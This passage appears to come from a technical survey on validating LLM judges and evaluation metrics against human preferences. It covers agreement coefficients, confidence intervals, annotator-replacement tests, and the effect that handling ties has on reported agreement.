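| Always picks X | 90% | 0 | 0.80 |
| Matches people in 82% of pairs, whichever system they prefer | 82% | 0.39 | 0.64 |

Always picking X has the highest raw agreement of the three rules, although it uses only the system's name and ignores the explanation. The rule in the last row does distinguish good explanations from bad ones within each group of pairs, but its kappa is the same as the random picker's when computed with side labels.

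A real metric is unlikely to use the systems' names, but its scores may depend on something that identifies the systems, such as length or formatting. The high agreement would then disappear when both explanations came from the same system, or when a new system wrote in a different style. Analysts can use system labels to detect this problem. They can also report agreement separately for pairs where people preferred X and pairs where people preferred Y. The random picker matches people on 90% of the first group and 10% of the second, whereas the rule in the last row matches them on 82% of each.

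### Coefficients that repeat one another

Rao and Callison-Burch surveyed 24 papers on LLM judges and show that when verdicts are binary, much of the evidence from reporting several coefficients is redundant. The phi coefficient, Pearson's correlation, Spearman's correlation, Kendall's tau-b and the Matthews correlation coefficient are then all equal, provided that both verdicts occur in each set of labels. Many validation studies still report several coefficients as if each confirmed the others.

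To see why, code "left" as 1 and "right" as 0, and call the four cells of the table $a = 40$, $b = 10$, $c = 20$ and $d = 30$, reading across the rows. Phi is simply the name for Pearson's correlation between two such columns of zeros and ones:

$$\phi = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}} = \frac{1200 - 200}{\sqrt{50 \times 50 \times 60 \times 40}} \approx 0.408.$$

Spearman's correlation is Pearson's correlation computed on ranks. Ranking people's scores turns their 50 zeros into 25.5 and their 50 ones into 75.5, the average rank of each group. This only shifts and stretches the scores, which doesn't change Pearson's correlation.

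Kendall's tau-b compares pairs of items. A pair is concordant if people and the metric order its items the same way, and discordant if they order them in opposite ways. With binary verdicts, each item from cell $a$ forms a concordant pair with each item from cell $d$, giving 40 × 30 = 1,200 concordant pairs. Items from cells $b$ and $c$ form 200 discordant pairs. Tau-b divides the difference by the geometric mean of the number of pairs with different human labels (50 × 50) and the number with different metric labels (60 × 40). The result is again 0.408.

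Cohen's kappa has the same quantity as phi, $ad - bc$, in its numerator but a different denominator. Kappa is never further from zero than phi, and the two are equal only when people and the metric use each label equally often. Here kappa is 0.400 and phi is 0.408, because the metric chose left in 60% of pairs and people did in 50%. With randomised sides, a gap between the coefficients therefore suggests that the metric favours one position. But a ten-point difference produces a gap of only 0.008 here, so the difference is easier to see in the table.

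The table also shows the direction of errors. If cells $b$ and $c$ were swapped, raw agreement, kappa and phi would all stay the same, but a metric that had been biased toward the left option would now be biased toward the right. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend reporting the full table, raw agreement with kappa, and at most one of the equivalent correlations. This advice applies only to binary verdicts. With ratings from 1 to 5, or with the size of the metric's margin, the correlations can differ and measure different things. Allowing ties also breaks the equivalence, because it adds a third verdict.

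Two further coefficients measure agreement within a group of raters. Fleiss' kappa counts how many of the possible pairs of raters gave the same verdict on an item. If five raters split four to one, six of the ten rater pairs agree. The coefficient averages this share over all items and corrects it for chance, using how often each verdict occurs overall. Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead and equals one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It can handle missing ratings, and on an ordered scale it can treat a 1 against a 5 as a worse disagreement than a 4 against a 5. For binary verdicts with no missing ratings, $R$ raters and $N$ items, Rao and Callison-Burch give the exact relation

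$$\alpha = \kappa_F + \frac{1-\kappa_F}{NR},$$

where $\kappa_F$ is Fleiss' kappa. With three raters, 100 items and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.6, the difference is about 0.001, so reporting both adds nothing.

### How precise the figure is

A different sample of claims would have given a somewhat different agreement figure. If a metric matches people on 80 of 100 independent pairs, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/100} = 0.04$, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 72% to 88%. With balanced labels, that corresponds to a kappa between 0.44 and 0.76, a range that includes both "moderate" and "substantial" agreement on the verbal scale.

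The formula assumes that the pairs are independent. Suppose the 100 pairs come from 20 claims, with five pairs for each. If the metric handles a claim badly, it may get all five pairs wrong. With a correlation of 0.5 between results for the same claim, the variance is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 times as large, and the interval widens to about 66% to 94%.

A bootstrap can account for this without a formula. The analyst draws 20 claims at random from the 20 in the sample, with replacement, so that some claims appear twice and others not at all. The new sample includes all the pairs for each claim drawn. The analyst computes agreement on it, repeats this several thousand times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Drawing individual pairs instead would break up the groups and usually make the interval too narrow, which is why Rao and Callison-Burch recommend resampling whole items.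 In PairPref, where each pair of situations shared a preference and a request, Lu and colleagues resampled complete pairs 5,000 times and obtained an interval from 0.965 to 1.000 for the kappa of 0.985.

With only 20 claims, even this interval is rough, and a more reliable one requires more claims.

### Human agreement as a yardstick

A common way to judge an agreement figure is to compare it with how often people agree with each other. If two raters agree on only 60% of pairs, it would be unreasonable to expect a metric to match a rater on 90%. Researchers often conclude that a metric performs at human level when its agreement at least matches the human figure, as Zheng and colleagues did for GPT-4's judgements of chatbot answers.

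The conclusion depends on which agreement figures they compare. Suppose one explanation in each pair really is better. Raters identify it 70% of the time and the metric 80% of the time, and all errors are independent. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong:

- The metric agrees with a single rater in 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of pairs.
- Two raters agree with each other in 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%.
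- A majority of five such raters, which is right 83.7% of the time as calculated earlier, agrees with the metric in 0.8 × 0.837 + 0.2 × 0.163 = 70%.

The metric is therefore four points above human agreement when scored against single raters and twelve points above when scored against the majority. Most of the twelve-point lead comes from using the majority as the reference, because any reasonably accurate judge agrees more often with a majority than with one person.

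This advantage can make a poor metric look better than a human rater. Under the same assumptions, any metric that is right more than 62% of the time will agree with the five-rater majority more often than two raters agree with each other. A metric that is right 65% of the time agrees with the majority 60% of the time, compared with 58% agreement between two raters, even though it is less accurate than every rater in the study.

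An analyst can also make the opposite mistake by comparing each rater with the majority of all five. The rater's own vote then counts towards that majority, which raises agreement to 75%. The metric, which had no vote, reaches only 70% and appears worse than the raters, although it is better. A fair comparison uses the same kind of reference for both and excludes each rater's own vote. Against a majority of five other people, a rater would reach 63% and the metric 70%.

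| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Rater with another rater | 58% |
| Metric with a rater | 62% |
| Rater with a majority of five other raters | 63% |
| Metric with a majority of five raters | 70% |
| Rater with a majority of five that includes the rater | 75% |

None of these figures could reach 100%, because the human labels contain errors. A perfect metric would agree with a single rater in only 70% of pairs and with the five-rater majority in 84%. An agreement figure without a matching human figure therefore doesn't show how much the metric could still improve.

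### The alternative annotator test

To compare an LLM judge fairly with human raters, Calderon and colleagues developed the alternative annotator test, a statistical test of whether the judge represents a group of raters at least as well as one of the group's own members does. They recommend at least three raters and find that 50 to 100 items are enough in most cases.

1. **Leave one rater out.** The test sets aside one rater's verdicts and treats the remaining raters as the reference.
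2. **Compare on each item.** The analyst calculates what share of the remaining raters agree with the judge, and what share agree with the excluded rater. The judge scores a point if its share is at least as high. The excluded rater scores a point under the same rule, so both score when the shares are equal.
3. **Average over items.** The judge's average score is its advantage probability over that rater, $\rho^f$. The rater's average is $\rho^h$.
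4. **Test the difference.** A paired t-test checks whether $\rho^f$ is greater than $\rho^h - \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the lower cost of the judge.
5. **Repeat and correct.** The analyst repeats these steps for every rater. Because several tests give several opportunities for a false positive, the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure then sets stricter limits for the p-values, so that on average at most 5% of the declared wins are false.
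6. **Count the wins.** The winning rate is the share of raters against whom the judge still wins after the correction. The judge passes if the rate is at least 0.5.

In the museum example, three raters chose A, one chose B and one declared a tie. If the judge chooses A and the analyst excludes the rater who chose B, the judge agrees with three of the remaining four raters and the excluded rater agrees with none, so only the judge scores. If the analyst instead excludes a rater who chose A, the judge and that rater each agree with two of the remaining four, so both score.

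The cost allowance can decide the outcome. Suppose that over 100 items the judge represents the others better than one rater does on 15 items, worse on 20 and equally well on 65. Its advantage probability is 0.80 and the rater's is 0.85, so the judge is slightly worse. The test statistic is

$$t = \frac{(\rho^h - \rho^f) - \varepsilon}{s/\sqrt{n}},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences, here about 0.59, and $n$ is the number of items. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, $t$ is about −2.5 and the p-value about 0.006. If the results were the same for all five raters, the judge would beat every one of them even after the correction. With $\varepsilon = 0$, it would beat none. A pass therefore doesn't show that the judge is better than people. It shows that any loss is smaller than the researchers were willing to accept.

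Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance $\varepsilon$ of 0.2 when the raters are experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers, since replacing an expert saves more money. In their tests of six language models on ten datasets, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset when $\varepsilon$ was above 0.3, and nearly every model failed when it was below 0.05. Researchers should therefore choose and justify the allowance before they see the results.

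The advantage probability averaged over all raters is useful for comparing judges but easy to misread, because it isn't corrected for chance and can be high when one label dominates. In a dataset of machine-written summaries, people gave 89% of them the top score for factual consistency. Mistral, a small model, also gave mostly top scores and reached an advantage probability of 0.87 on this quality, while other models were around 0.45. Yet across the whole dataset, the correlation between Mistral's scores and people's was only 0.12. Calderon and colleagues argue that Mistral's advantage probability captures a real similarity in how the scores are distributed. But a rule that gave every summary the top score would also do well, so they offer a version of the test that gives rare labels more weight.

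The test's result also depends on the raters. Careless raters are easier to beat, and a researcher could recruit them deliberately. When raters disagree for other reasons, the comparison becomes noisy and a good judge may fail the test. Calderon and colleagues therefore ask researchers to describe the raters and report how well they agreed, and to use a smaller allowance and more items when agreement is low.

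### Testing a judge when raters see different items

The alternative annotator test requires each rater to judge many items. In crowdsourced studies, a rater may judge only a few, and many datasets don't record who gave which verdict. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a version that needs neither fixed raters nor their identities. Eleven of the 20 datasets in its experiments did not meet the requirements of the earlier tests.

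The AltRA-Test compares agreement within two panels. For each item, it draws several human verdicts, usually three, to form an all-human panel. It then replaces one of them at random with the judge's verdict to form a mixed panel. The analyst calculates Krippendorff's alpha for both panels over a resampled set of items, and repeats the process several hundred times. The judge passes if the replacement lowers alpha by less than a set margin in at least 95% of the repetitions.

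The default margin for three-person panels is 10% of the human disagreement, or $0.1 \times (1 - \alpha_h)$, where $\alpha_h$ is the alpha of the all-human panel. If people reach an alpha of 0.40, the margin is 0.06 and the mixed panel's alpha may fall to 0.34. The margin adapts to the task, so researchers don't have to choose one according to the type of rater.

Omar and colleagues checked the test in simulations where they knew the right answers. With 200 items, it accepted 98% of simulated judges that were more accurate than the simulated humans, and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. At the same rate of wrong acceptances, it accepted more of the better judges than the alternative annotator test did. One real dataset, of image labels, had independent correct answers. On that dataset, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average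 person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. Across all 20 datasets, judges passed in 71 of 201 cases with a standard prompt, and in 95 when each judge used its best prompt.

The test needs more data when verdicts are binary. With two labels and 200 items, it accepted only 82% of the better judges, compared with at least 98% when there were four or more labels. A validation study that uses only decisive pairs has two labels, so the 100 items that are often enough elsewhere may be too few.

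**Low human agreement.** Passing the test means little when people barely agree with each other. Suppose a judge answers at random but uses each label as often as people do. When it joins two people on a panel, only one of the three pairs of members is entirely human, so alpha falls to about a third of its original value. If the human alpha is 0.40, the loss is about 0.27, far more than the margin of 0.06. If the human alpha is 0.09, the loss is only 0.06, which is within the margin of 0.09, so the random judge passes. In the simulations, random judges began to pass when human agreement was below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs fell below that level.

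**Shared errors.** The test also can't detect errors that the judge shares with human raters. If both favour fluent explanations, replacing a rater with the judge will leave agreement unchanged or even raise it. Omar and colleagues simulated one kind of shared bias and found that the test still rarely accepted the less accurate judges, but they acknowledge that shared error limits every test that relies on human labels. This includes the alternative annotator test, in which a judge that always gives the majority verdict gets a perfect advantage probability even when the majority is wrong.

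**Differences between groups.** A judge may represent the rater pool as a whole but not every group in it. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when the panels came from all raters, but only one passed in every one of 13 demographic groups.

### An example with low human agreement

In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5-mini to judge which of two machine-written arguments for banning single-use plastics was better. To validate the judge, they showed 288 people 10 pairs each, from a set of 50 pairs, and each person had to pick one argument from each pair. The judge agreed with the human majority on 72.0% of pairs, and its advantage probability was 0.841. Two people who saw the same pair agreed only 56.0% of the time, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.118.

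The gap between 72% and 56% exaggerates the judge's lead, because the first figure measures agreement with the majority and the second measures agreement between individual participants. A pairwise agreement of 56% implies that a typical participant sided with the majority at most about 67% of the time, which is the fairer figure to compare with 72%. The judge's figure also comes from only 50 pairs, so its 95% interval runs from about 60% to 84%. The data therefore don't show whether the judge follows the majority more closely than a typical participant does.

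The advantage probability needs a baseline too. A judge that flipped a coin would side with the minority half the time, and it would lose to the excluded participant only when it did so and that participant was in the majority. With at most 67% of participants in the majority, it would lose at most about 34% of comparisons, so its advantage probability would be at least 0.66. The 0.841 is about halfway between this baseline and a perfect score.

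Bamberger and colleagues conclude that, for this topic and judge, the automatic signal aligns well with human judgement. The judge picks the majority's choice more often than chance. But human agreement was below the minimum of 0.2 that Omar and colleagues recommend, so the majority's choice was often one that many participants would have rejected.

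## What to do with ties

The same metric can agree with people on 83% of pairs or on 56%, depending on how the analyst treats ties. A tie occurs when raters see no difference between two explanations, or when the metric gives both the same score or scores that differ by less than its tie threshold. The table shows invented results for 100 pairs.

| | Metric: A better | Metric: tie | Metric: B better | Total |
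|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People: A better** | 24 | 6 | 5 | 35 |
| **People: tie** | 11 | 8 | 11 | 30 |
| **People: B better** | 5 | 6 | 24 | 35 |
| **Total** | 40 | 20 | 40 | 100 |

If the analyst drops every pair with a tie on either side, 58 pairs remain. The metric matches people on 48 of them, so raw agreement is 83% and Cohen's kappa is 0.66.

If the analyst drops only the human ties, 70 decisive pairs remain, and the metric ties on 12 of them. Counting those 12 as errors gives 48/70, or 69%. Giving half credit for each gives 54/70, or 77%, which is the metric's average score if the analyst broke its ties by coin flip.

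The analyst can also keep all 100 pairs and treat a tie as a third verdict. The metric then matches the human verdict on 24 + 8 + 24 = 56 pairs. Chance agreement is 0.35 × 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.20 + 0.35 × 0.40 = 0.34, so kappa is 0.33, half its value without ties.

All of these figures are correct, but the 83% is easy to misread. It leaves out pairs that either people or the metric rated as ties, and someone using the metric on new pairs doesn't know which ones people would call ties. In the table, the metric scores one explanation higher on 80 pairs. People prefer that explanation on 48 of them (60%), see no difference on 22, and prefer the other explanation on 10.

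### Ties in MT-Bench

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues reported the well-known finding that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time. That figure excludes ties, but they also reported results with ties included. Their 58 raters, mostly graduate students, compared chatbot answers to the 80 questions in the MT-Bench benchmark. Each question had a follow-up, but the table covers only answers to the initial questions, with vote counts in brackets.

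| Comparison | With ties | Without ties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 comparing pairs, and a person | 66% (1,343) | 85% (859) |
| GPT-4 grading single answers, and a person | 60% (1,280) | 85% (739) |
| Two people | 63% (721) | 81% (479) |
| GPT-4 comparing pairs, and GPT-4 grading single answers | 70% (1,138) | 97% (662) |

Agreement is lower with ties partly because three verdicts are harder to match than two. A random guess would be right 33% of the time with ties and 50% without. GPT-4's pairwise verdicts achieved 49% of the possible improvement over chance with ties and 70% without, so the extra verdict explains only part of the difference.

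When GPT-4 compared pairs of answers, it agreed with people more often than people agreed with one another, whether ties were included or excluded. When it graded single answers, it exceeded the human agreement rate only with ties excluded. With ties included, its rate was 60%, compared with 63% between people. No judge can agree with individual voters more often than the voters' own majority does, and Zheng and colleagues put that maximum at 81% with ties and 90% without. GPT-4's pairwise verdicts were therefore about 15 points below the maximum with ties and five points below it without.

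Dropping ties can also hide differences between judges. Without ties, GPT-4 seemed to do equally well whether it compared pairs or graded single answers, but with ties the pairwise method was six points better. The effect was larger on about 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. With ties, GPT-4 agreed with the visitors 64% of the time, GPT-3.5 54% and Claude 53%. Without ties, the figures were 87%, 83% and 84%. GPT-4's lead therefore shrank from 10 or 11 points to 3 or 4, but the weaker judges were scored on fewer votes (1,567 for GPT-3.5 and 1,475 for Claude, compared with 1,944 for GPT-4).

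The researchers recorded a tie whenever a judge's verdict flipped with the order of the answers, so many of the judges' ties did not mean that the answers were equally good. In a separate test with deliberately similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 65% of the time, GPT-3.5 46% and Claude 24%. A judge that often picks whichever answer comes first will produce many ties, and dropping them removes its least reliable verdicts from the agreement figure. The number of human ties also depended on the study's design, because the instructions asked raters to use the tie button "sparsely".

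### How Kendall's tau handles ties

Machine translation researchers have dealt with this problem for years. The Workshop on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a regular competition that ranks metrics by how well their scores match human scores, usually with some version of Kendall's tau. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) shows that these versions differ mainly in how they treat ties.

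Every version starts by counting concordant pairs, which people and the metric rank the same way, and discordant pairs, which they rank in opposite ways. The opening table has $C = 48$ concordant pairs and $D = 10$ discordant ones. Of the remaining pairs, $T_h = 22$ are tied only by people, $T_m = 12$ only by the metric and $T_{hm} = 8$ by both.

WMT has used three versions that ignore human ties altogether. Here are their values for the opening table:

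| Treatment of the metric's ties | Formula | Tau | Raw agreement | Used by WMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | $(C-D)/(C+D)$ | 0.66 | 83% | 2013 |
| Counted as errors | $(C-D-T_m)/(C+D+T_m)$ | 0.37 | 69% | 2010–2012, 2017–2020 |
| Given half credit | $(C-D)/(C+D+T_m)$ | 0.54 | 77% | 2014–2016 |

Each tau is twice the raw agreement minus one, so these versions express the earlier percentages on a scale from −1 to 1. A metric's result could therefore change a lot between two years if the formula changed, even if the metric and the human scores stayed the same.

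Deutsch and colleagues use six texts to show the problem with ignoring human ties. People score the texts 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, which reproduces all six tied pairs and misranks only the last two texts. Another scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which correctly ranks all nine pairs that people scored differently but also ranks the four texts that people scored equally. Counting ties, the first metric gets one of the 15 pairs wrong and the second gets six wrong.

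All three formulas in the table still give the second metric a perfect 1.0 and the first 0.78. Tau-b, which WMT used in 2021 and 2022, scores them almost equally, with 0.78 for the first and 0.77 for the second.

Ties can also raise a metric's result. WMT often calculated tau for each source sentence, across the translations by about 15 systems, and then averaged the results. If a metric gives every translation of a sentence the same score, tau is undefined and the sentence drops out of the average. Deutsch and colleagues demonstrated this with Metric-X, a metric trained to predict human scores. They sorted its scores into a few equally wide buckets, so that similar scores became identical. Difficult sentences, where the translations had similar scores, dropped out, and the average tau-b rose considerably.

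Something similar had happened by accident in the 2022 ranking. MaTESe, a metric that marks individual errors and produces many ties, beat Metric-X on English-to-German translations by 0.281 to 0.270, but its average covered only 773 sentences, while Metric-X's covered 1,133. On the same 773 sentences, Metric-X scored higher than MaTESe, at 0.296.

Counting the metric's ties as errors causes the opposite problem. It rewards a metric for breaking ties at random, which should not improve its score. Under that formula, MaTESe scored −0.459, and random tie-breaking would have raised its score to about 0.15.

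### Giving credit for correct ties

As a solution, Deutsch and colleagues propose counting a correctly predicted tie as a success:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{C + T_{hm}}{C + D + T_h + T_m + T_{hm}}.$$

This accuracy is the same as raw agreement on all three verdicts, so it is 56% for the opening table. In the example with six texts, the first metric scores 14/15 (0.93) and the second 9/15 (0.60). The accuracy is always defined, and difficult sentences still count when a metric ties them.

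Metrics with finely graded scores almost never produce exact ties. In the English–German data, people gave both translations the same score in 53% of pairs, but Metric-X did so in only 0.7%. Deutsch and colleagues therefore add tie calibration, which tries every score difference in the data as the threshold for a tie and keeps the one that gives the highest accuracy.

Suppose a metric's absolute margins on six pairs are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.2. People call the first two pairs ties, and the metric's preference matches theirs on all the others except the pair at 0.5. Without a tie threshold, the metric gets three of the six pairs right. If margins below a threshold between 0.2 and 0.3 count as ties, it gets five right. Raising the threshold just above 0.3 lowers the total to four, because the third pair, which the metric had right, becomes a tie. Calibration therefore sets the threshold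 just above 0.2.

The resulting accuracy should be compared with that of a constant metric that calls every pair a tie. On the English–German data, the constant metric scored 0.534, and the top metric, Metric-X, scored 0.605. A high enough threshold makes any metric call every pair a tie, so no metric can score below 0.534 on the data used to calibrate it. Metric-X achieved only about 15% of the possible improvement from 0.534 to 1.

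A single accuracy figure also doesn't show whether a metric is better at recognising ties or at ranking texts. Deutsch and colleagues suggest reporting precision and recall for ties and preferences separately. In the opening table, 8 of the metric's 20 ties were also human ties (a precision of 40%), and it found 8 of the 30 human ties (a recall of 27%). For preferences, precision was 60% and recall 69%. In the translation data, the metric COMET-22 was better at recognising ties than at ranking, probably because so many of the tied translations had no errors.

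### Thresholds that don't transfer

A threshold that works on one dataset may fail on another. Deutsch and colleagues calibrated a threshold for the metric BLEURT-20 on 2021 data and applied it to 2022 data, and vice versa. For English-to-German translation, the best threshold moved by 0.03 and accuracy changed by about 2%. For Chinese-to-English, the thresholds did not transfer well. The researchers suspect this is because people tied 23% of pairs in one year and 41% in the other.

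They argue that calibrating on the test data is still fair for comparing metrics, because every metric gets its best threshold. But anyone using a metric on new explanations has to set the threshold before seeing human verdicts on them. A validation study for that purpose should choose the threshold on one set of claims and report accuracy on another.

*Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2025) used the same human votes for both steps. It scored chatbot answers by how many relevant facts, or "nuggets", each one contained, and compared these scores with human votes from about 5,100 comparisons of chatbots that search the web. It tried thresholds from 0.05 to 0.15 and chose 0.07, because at that value the metric split human ties most evenly between the first answer, the second answer and a tie. With a perfectly even split, the metric would match only about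 a third of human ties, which is no better than guessing.

With this threshold, the metric matched people in 54.7% of the comparisons where they preferred the first answer and 52.5% of those where they preferred the second. When the researchers took facts only from the two answers, instead of also using web pages, they had fewer facts and coarser scores, so they raised the threshold to 0.1. The right threshold therefore depends on how fine-grained the metric's scores are as well as on the data.

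Even a well-chosen threshold can produce inconsistent verdicts. Suppose three explanations score 1.0, 1.8 and 2.6 and the threshold is 1. The first ties with the second and the second with the third, but the third beats the first. Using a single threshold also requires assuming that a given margin means the same thing everywhere on the scale, so that the difference between 9 and 8 is as large as the difference between 3 and 2.

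### What a tie can mean

Raters can declare a tie for several reasons. The explanations might be equally good, such as two explanations of the museum answer that cite the same opening hours in different words. The claim might be so simple that almost any explanation will do. Both explanations might be useless, for example if each only repeats that the claim is false. Or the rater might be unable to decide whether A's evidence outweighs B's background information.

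Rating systems for chatbots usually assume that a draw means the two chatbots are equally good, so a system such as Elo moves their ratings closer together after a draw. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, using three datasets in which 30–40% of the votes were draws. They ran four rating systems with and without updates for draws. Skipping these updates improved the prediction of later votes, including draws, by 0.5% to 3.0% in relative terms, depending on the system. Leaving out the same number of votes at random made almost no difference. The draws therefore seem to have been misleading evidence that two chatbots were equally good.

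Draws were more closely related to the query than to the gap between the two chatbots' ratings. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 queries for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest queries and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, probably because both chatbots gave much the same correct answer. The rating gap made little difference, with slightly fewer draws only in the 10% of votes where it was widest.

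Lee found a much stronger link between ties and closeness. Among pairs of chatbots with at least 200 decisive votes, the median tie rate was 11.4%. It was 21.1% among the pairs whose decisive votes were split 60:40 or more evenly. Across the full set of pairs, the correlation between the tie rate and the strength of people's preference was −0.575.

Lee measured closeness by the votes between the two chatbots being compared, whereas Tang and colleagues used overall ratings, which are a rougher guide to how two particular chatbots compare. Their tie rates also differ so much that the two studies probably used different samples or definitions of a tie. Either way, tied pairs are not a random sample of all pairs. Dropping them removes easy queries, closely matched texts or both. An easy query can produce a pair that is hard to rank because both answers are good.

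Studies can ask raters why they chose a tie. In *ReFigBench*, the study of scientific figures rebuilt as slides, annotators marked each tie as a shared success or a shared failure. These labels would help validate an LLM judge that grades explanations one at a time. If the judge gives 8 out of 10 to each of two useless explanations, its tie matches the human tie even though both grades are far too high.

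### Judges that declare too many ties

*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) shows that an LLM judge's ties can also have different causes. Developers often tell judges to ignore superficial features such as citation formatting. A judge given this instruction should declare a tie if two answers differ only in formatting, but the instruction can also lead it to declare a tie when one answer is better.

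The researchers built 100 pairs of answers in which both answers reached the same correct conclusion. One answer gave the complete chain of reasoning, while the other looked better sourced but left out or weakened a necessary step. Two annotators, working independently, both preferred the complete answer in 91 pairs. In another 100 pairs, the answers differed so slightly that both annotators preferred the more specific one in only one pair. A tie is therefore an error on most of the first set but a reasonable verdict on most of the second.

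The researchers then gave three commercial models increasingly strict instructions to ignore citations. On the pairs with a slight difference, GPT-5.5 had chosen the weaker, better-sourced answer 50.5% of the time, and strict instructions reduced this to zero. But on the pairs with a clear difference, even some of the milder instructions also turned correct preferences into ties. The models could still tell right answers from wrong ones with at least 93% accuracy, but they had become worse at recognising better reasoning behind the same answer, which a judge of explanations must be able to do.

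A different procedure avoided most of the loss but required an extra call for each comparison. In the first call, the model rewrote both answers without their citations, keeping the reasoning and noting any missing support. In the second, it compared the rewritten versions and chose the complete answer in 96.5% to 100% of cases across the reported settings.

Agreement calculated without the judge's ties can be high even when the judge often fails to choose the answer that annotators preferred. Suppose a judge chooses the complete answer in 30 of the 91 pairs where both annotators preferred it and declares a tie in the other 61. Its agreement is 100% if ties are dropped and 33% if they count as errors.

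### Whether to exclude ties

The main reason to exclude human ties is that a tied pair has no preferred explanation for the metric to predict, so it is no help in a study that tests only whether the metric picks the explanation people prefer. If ties are included, any metric with finely graded scores also needs a tie threshold, and the result depends partly on that threshold. Human ties also partly reflect raters' habits, as they did among the painting experts.

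Lee leaves out ties for a related reason and measured the effect of doing so. For a pair of chatbots at the 10th percentile, where preferences are weak, the winner's share of decisive votes was 13.3 percentage points above an even split. Counting each tie as half a vote for each side reduced this to 10.5 points, and counting all ties against one side reduced it to 9.3. With that last method, a study would need about twice as many votes to detect the preference.

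The argument against excluding ties is that it removes the most difficult pairs from the test, even though the metric will still have to score such pairs in later use. A metric that favors one of two equally good explanations is not penalized for it. In the opening table, the metric did this on 22 of the 30 human ties, and the 83% figure would be the same if it had done so on all 30.

Excluding the metric's own ties is harder to defend than excluding human ties. Excluding human ties removes the same pairs for every metric, so the results remain comparable. If evaluators also exclude each metric's ties, each metric is tested on different pairs, and one that gives tied scores to difficult pairs will look better than one that ranks every pair. The metric with more ties may be less useful in practice because, for example, tied scores don't help a developer choose the best of several candidate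 explanations.

A study can publish the full three-by-three table of human verdicts against metric verdicts, where each verdict is that the first explanation is better, the second is better, or the two are tied. Readers can then calculate agreement on the pairs where people preferred one explanation, either counting the metric's ties as errors or giving them half credit. They can also check how often the metric scores one explanation higher when people judged the pair a tie.

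### Filtering by margin

Some studies go further and report agreement only for easy pairs, either those where the metric's margin was large or those where people mostly agreed with one another.

In *ReFigBench*, the judge's 72.4% agreement with decisive annotations depended heavily on its margin, measured on a 100-point scale.

| Judge's margin | Decisive annotations | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2 points | 306 | 46.7% |
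| 2 to under 5 points | 610 | 58.2% |
| 5 to under 10 points | 816 | 70.2% |
| 10 points or more | 1,258 | 87.0% |

The overall figure therefore depends partly on which slides the study compared. Margins of 10 points or more make up 42% of the annotations. If all four groups were the same size, the same judge's overall agreement would be 65.5%. Zheng and colleagues saw a similar pattern on MT-Bench, where GPT-4's agreement with people, excluding ties, rose from about 70% for closely matched chatbots to nearly 100% for very unequal ones.

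*ReFigBench* interprets margins under two points as ties between slides of equal quality. The table doesn't establish this, because all 306 annotations in that group recorded a human preference. The slides may have been equally good, with annotators choosing more or less at random, or the judge may have missed a difference that people could see. Collecting several annotations for each pair would help distinguish these explanations. Averaging three runs of the judge raised agreement to 53.2% in the lowest-margin group and 90.9% in the highest, so random variation in the judge's scores accounts for some of the errors.

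When the researchers included the 1,280 tied annotations and counted a tie as a third verdict, agreement was 51.2% with a tie threshold of zero, 52.6% with two points and 50.9% with five. Kappa was between 0.25 and 0.28. With a threshold of zero, the judge almost never declares a tie, so it misses nearly all the human ties, which make up 30% of the annotations. It agrees with 72.4% of the remaining 70%, or about 51% of the total. Raising the threshold matches more human ties but turns a similar number of correct preferences into ties.

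The treatment of ties affects the paper's claim that the judge agrees with annotators more often than annotators agree with one another. On 154 pairs with more than one annotation, annotators agreed 59.1% of the time, but the paper does not specify how it treated ties in this figure. If it excluded them, the judge's comparable figure is 72.4%, which supports the claim. If it counted them as a third verdict, the judge's comparable figure is 51–53%, which contradicts the claim.

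### Filtering by consensus

*RWGBench*, the benchmark for related-work sections, selected pairs by how much people agreed. Its LLM judge matched "all high-consensus human writing-quality preferences", meaning those where at least 75% of the non-tied votes went to the same text. There were only five, and random guessing would match them all about 3% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the judge's true rate of agreement runs from 48% to 100%.

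These five are almost half of the judge's 11 matches on 17 decisive preferences. It matched six of the other 12, as many as we would expect by chance. This sample is too small to show that the judge fails on closer pairs, but it gives no evidence that the judge succeeds on them.

The same paper compared its judge, GPT-5.5, with Claude and Gemini. On pairs where neither model gave a tie, GPT-5.5 ranked the texts the same way as Claude 95.3% of the time and as Gemini 93.4% of the time. But these pairs made up only 62.1% of the total for Claude and 55.1% for Gemini, because a scale from 1 to 5 produces many equal scores. GPT-5.5 therefore shared a preference with Claude on only 59% of all pairs, and with Gemini on only 51%. The paper also reports Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, at 0.906 for Claude and 0.869 for Gemini. Gamma is $(C-D)/(C+D)$, the same formula that WMT used in 2013, so these values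 restate the 95.3% and 93.4% on a scale from -1 to 1.

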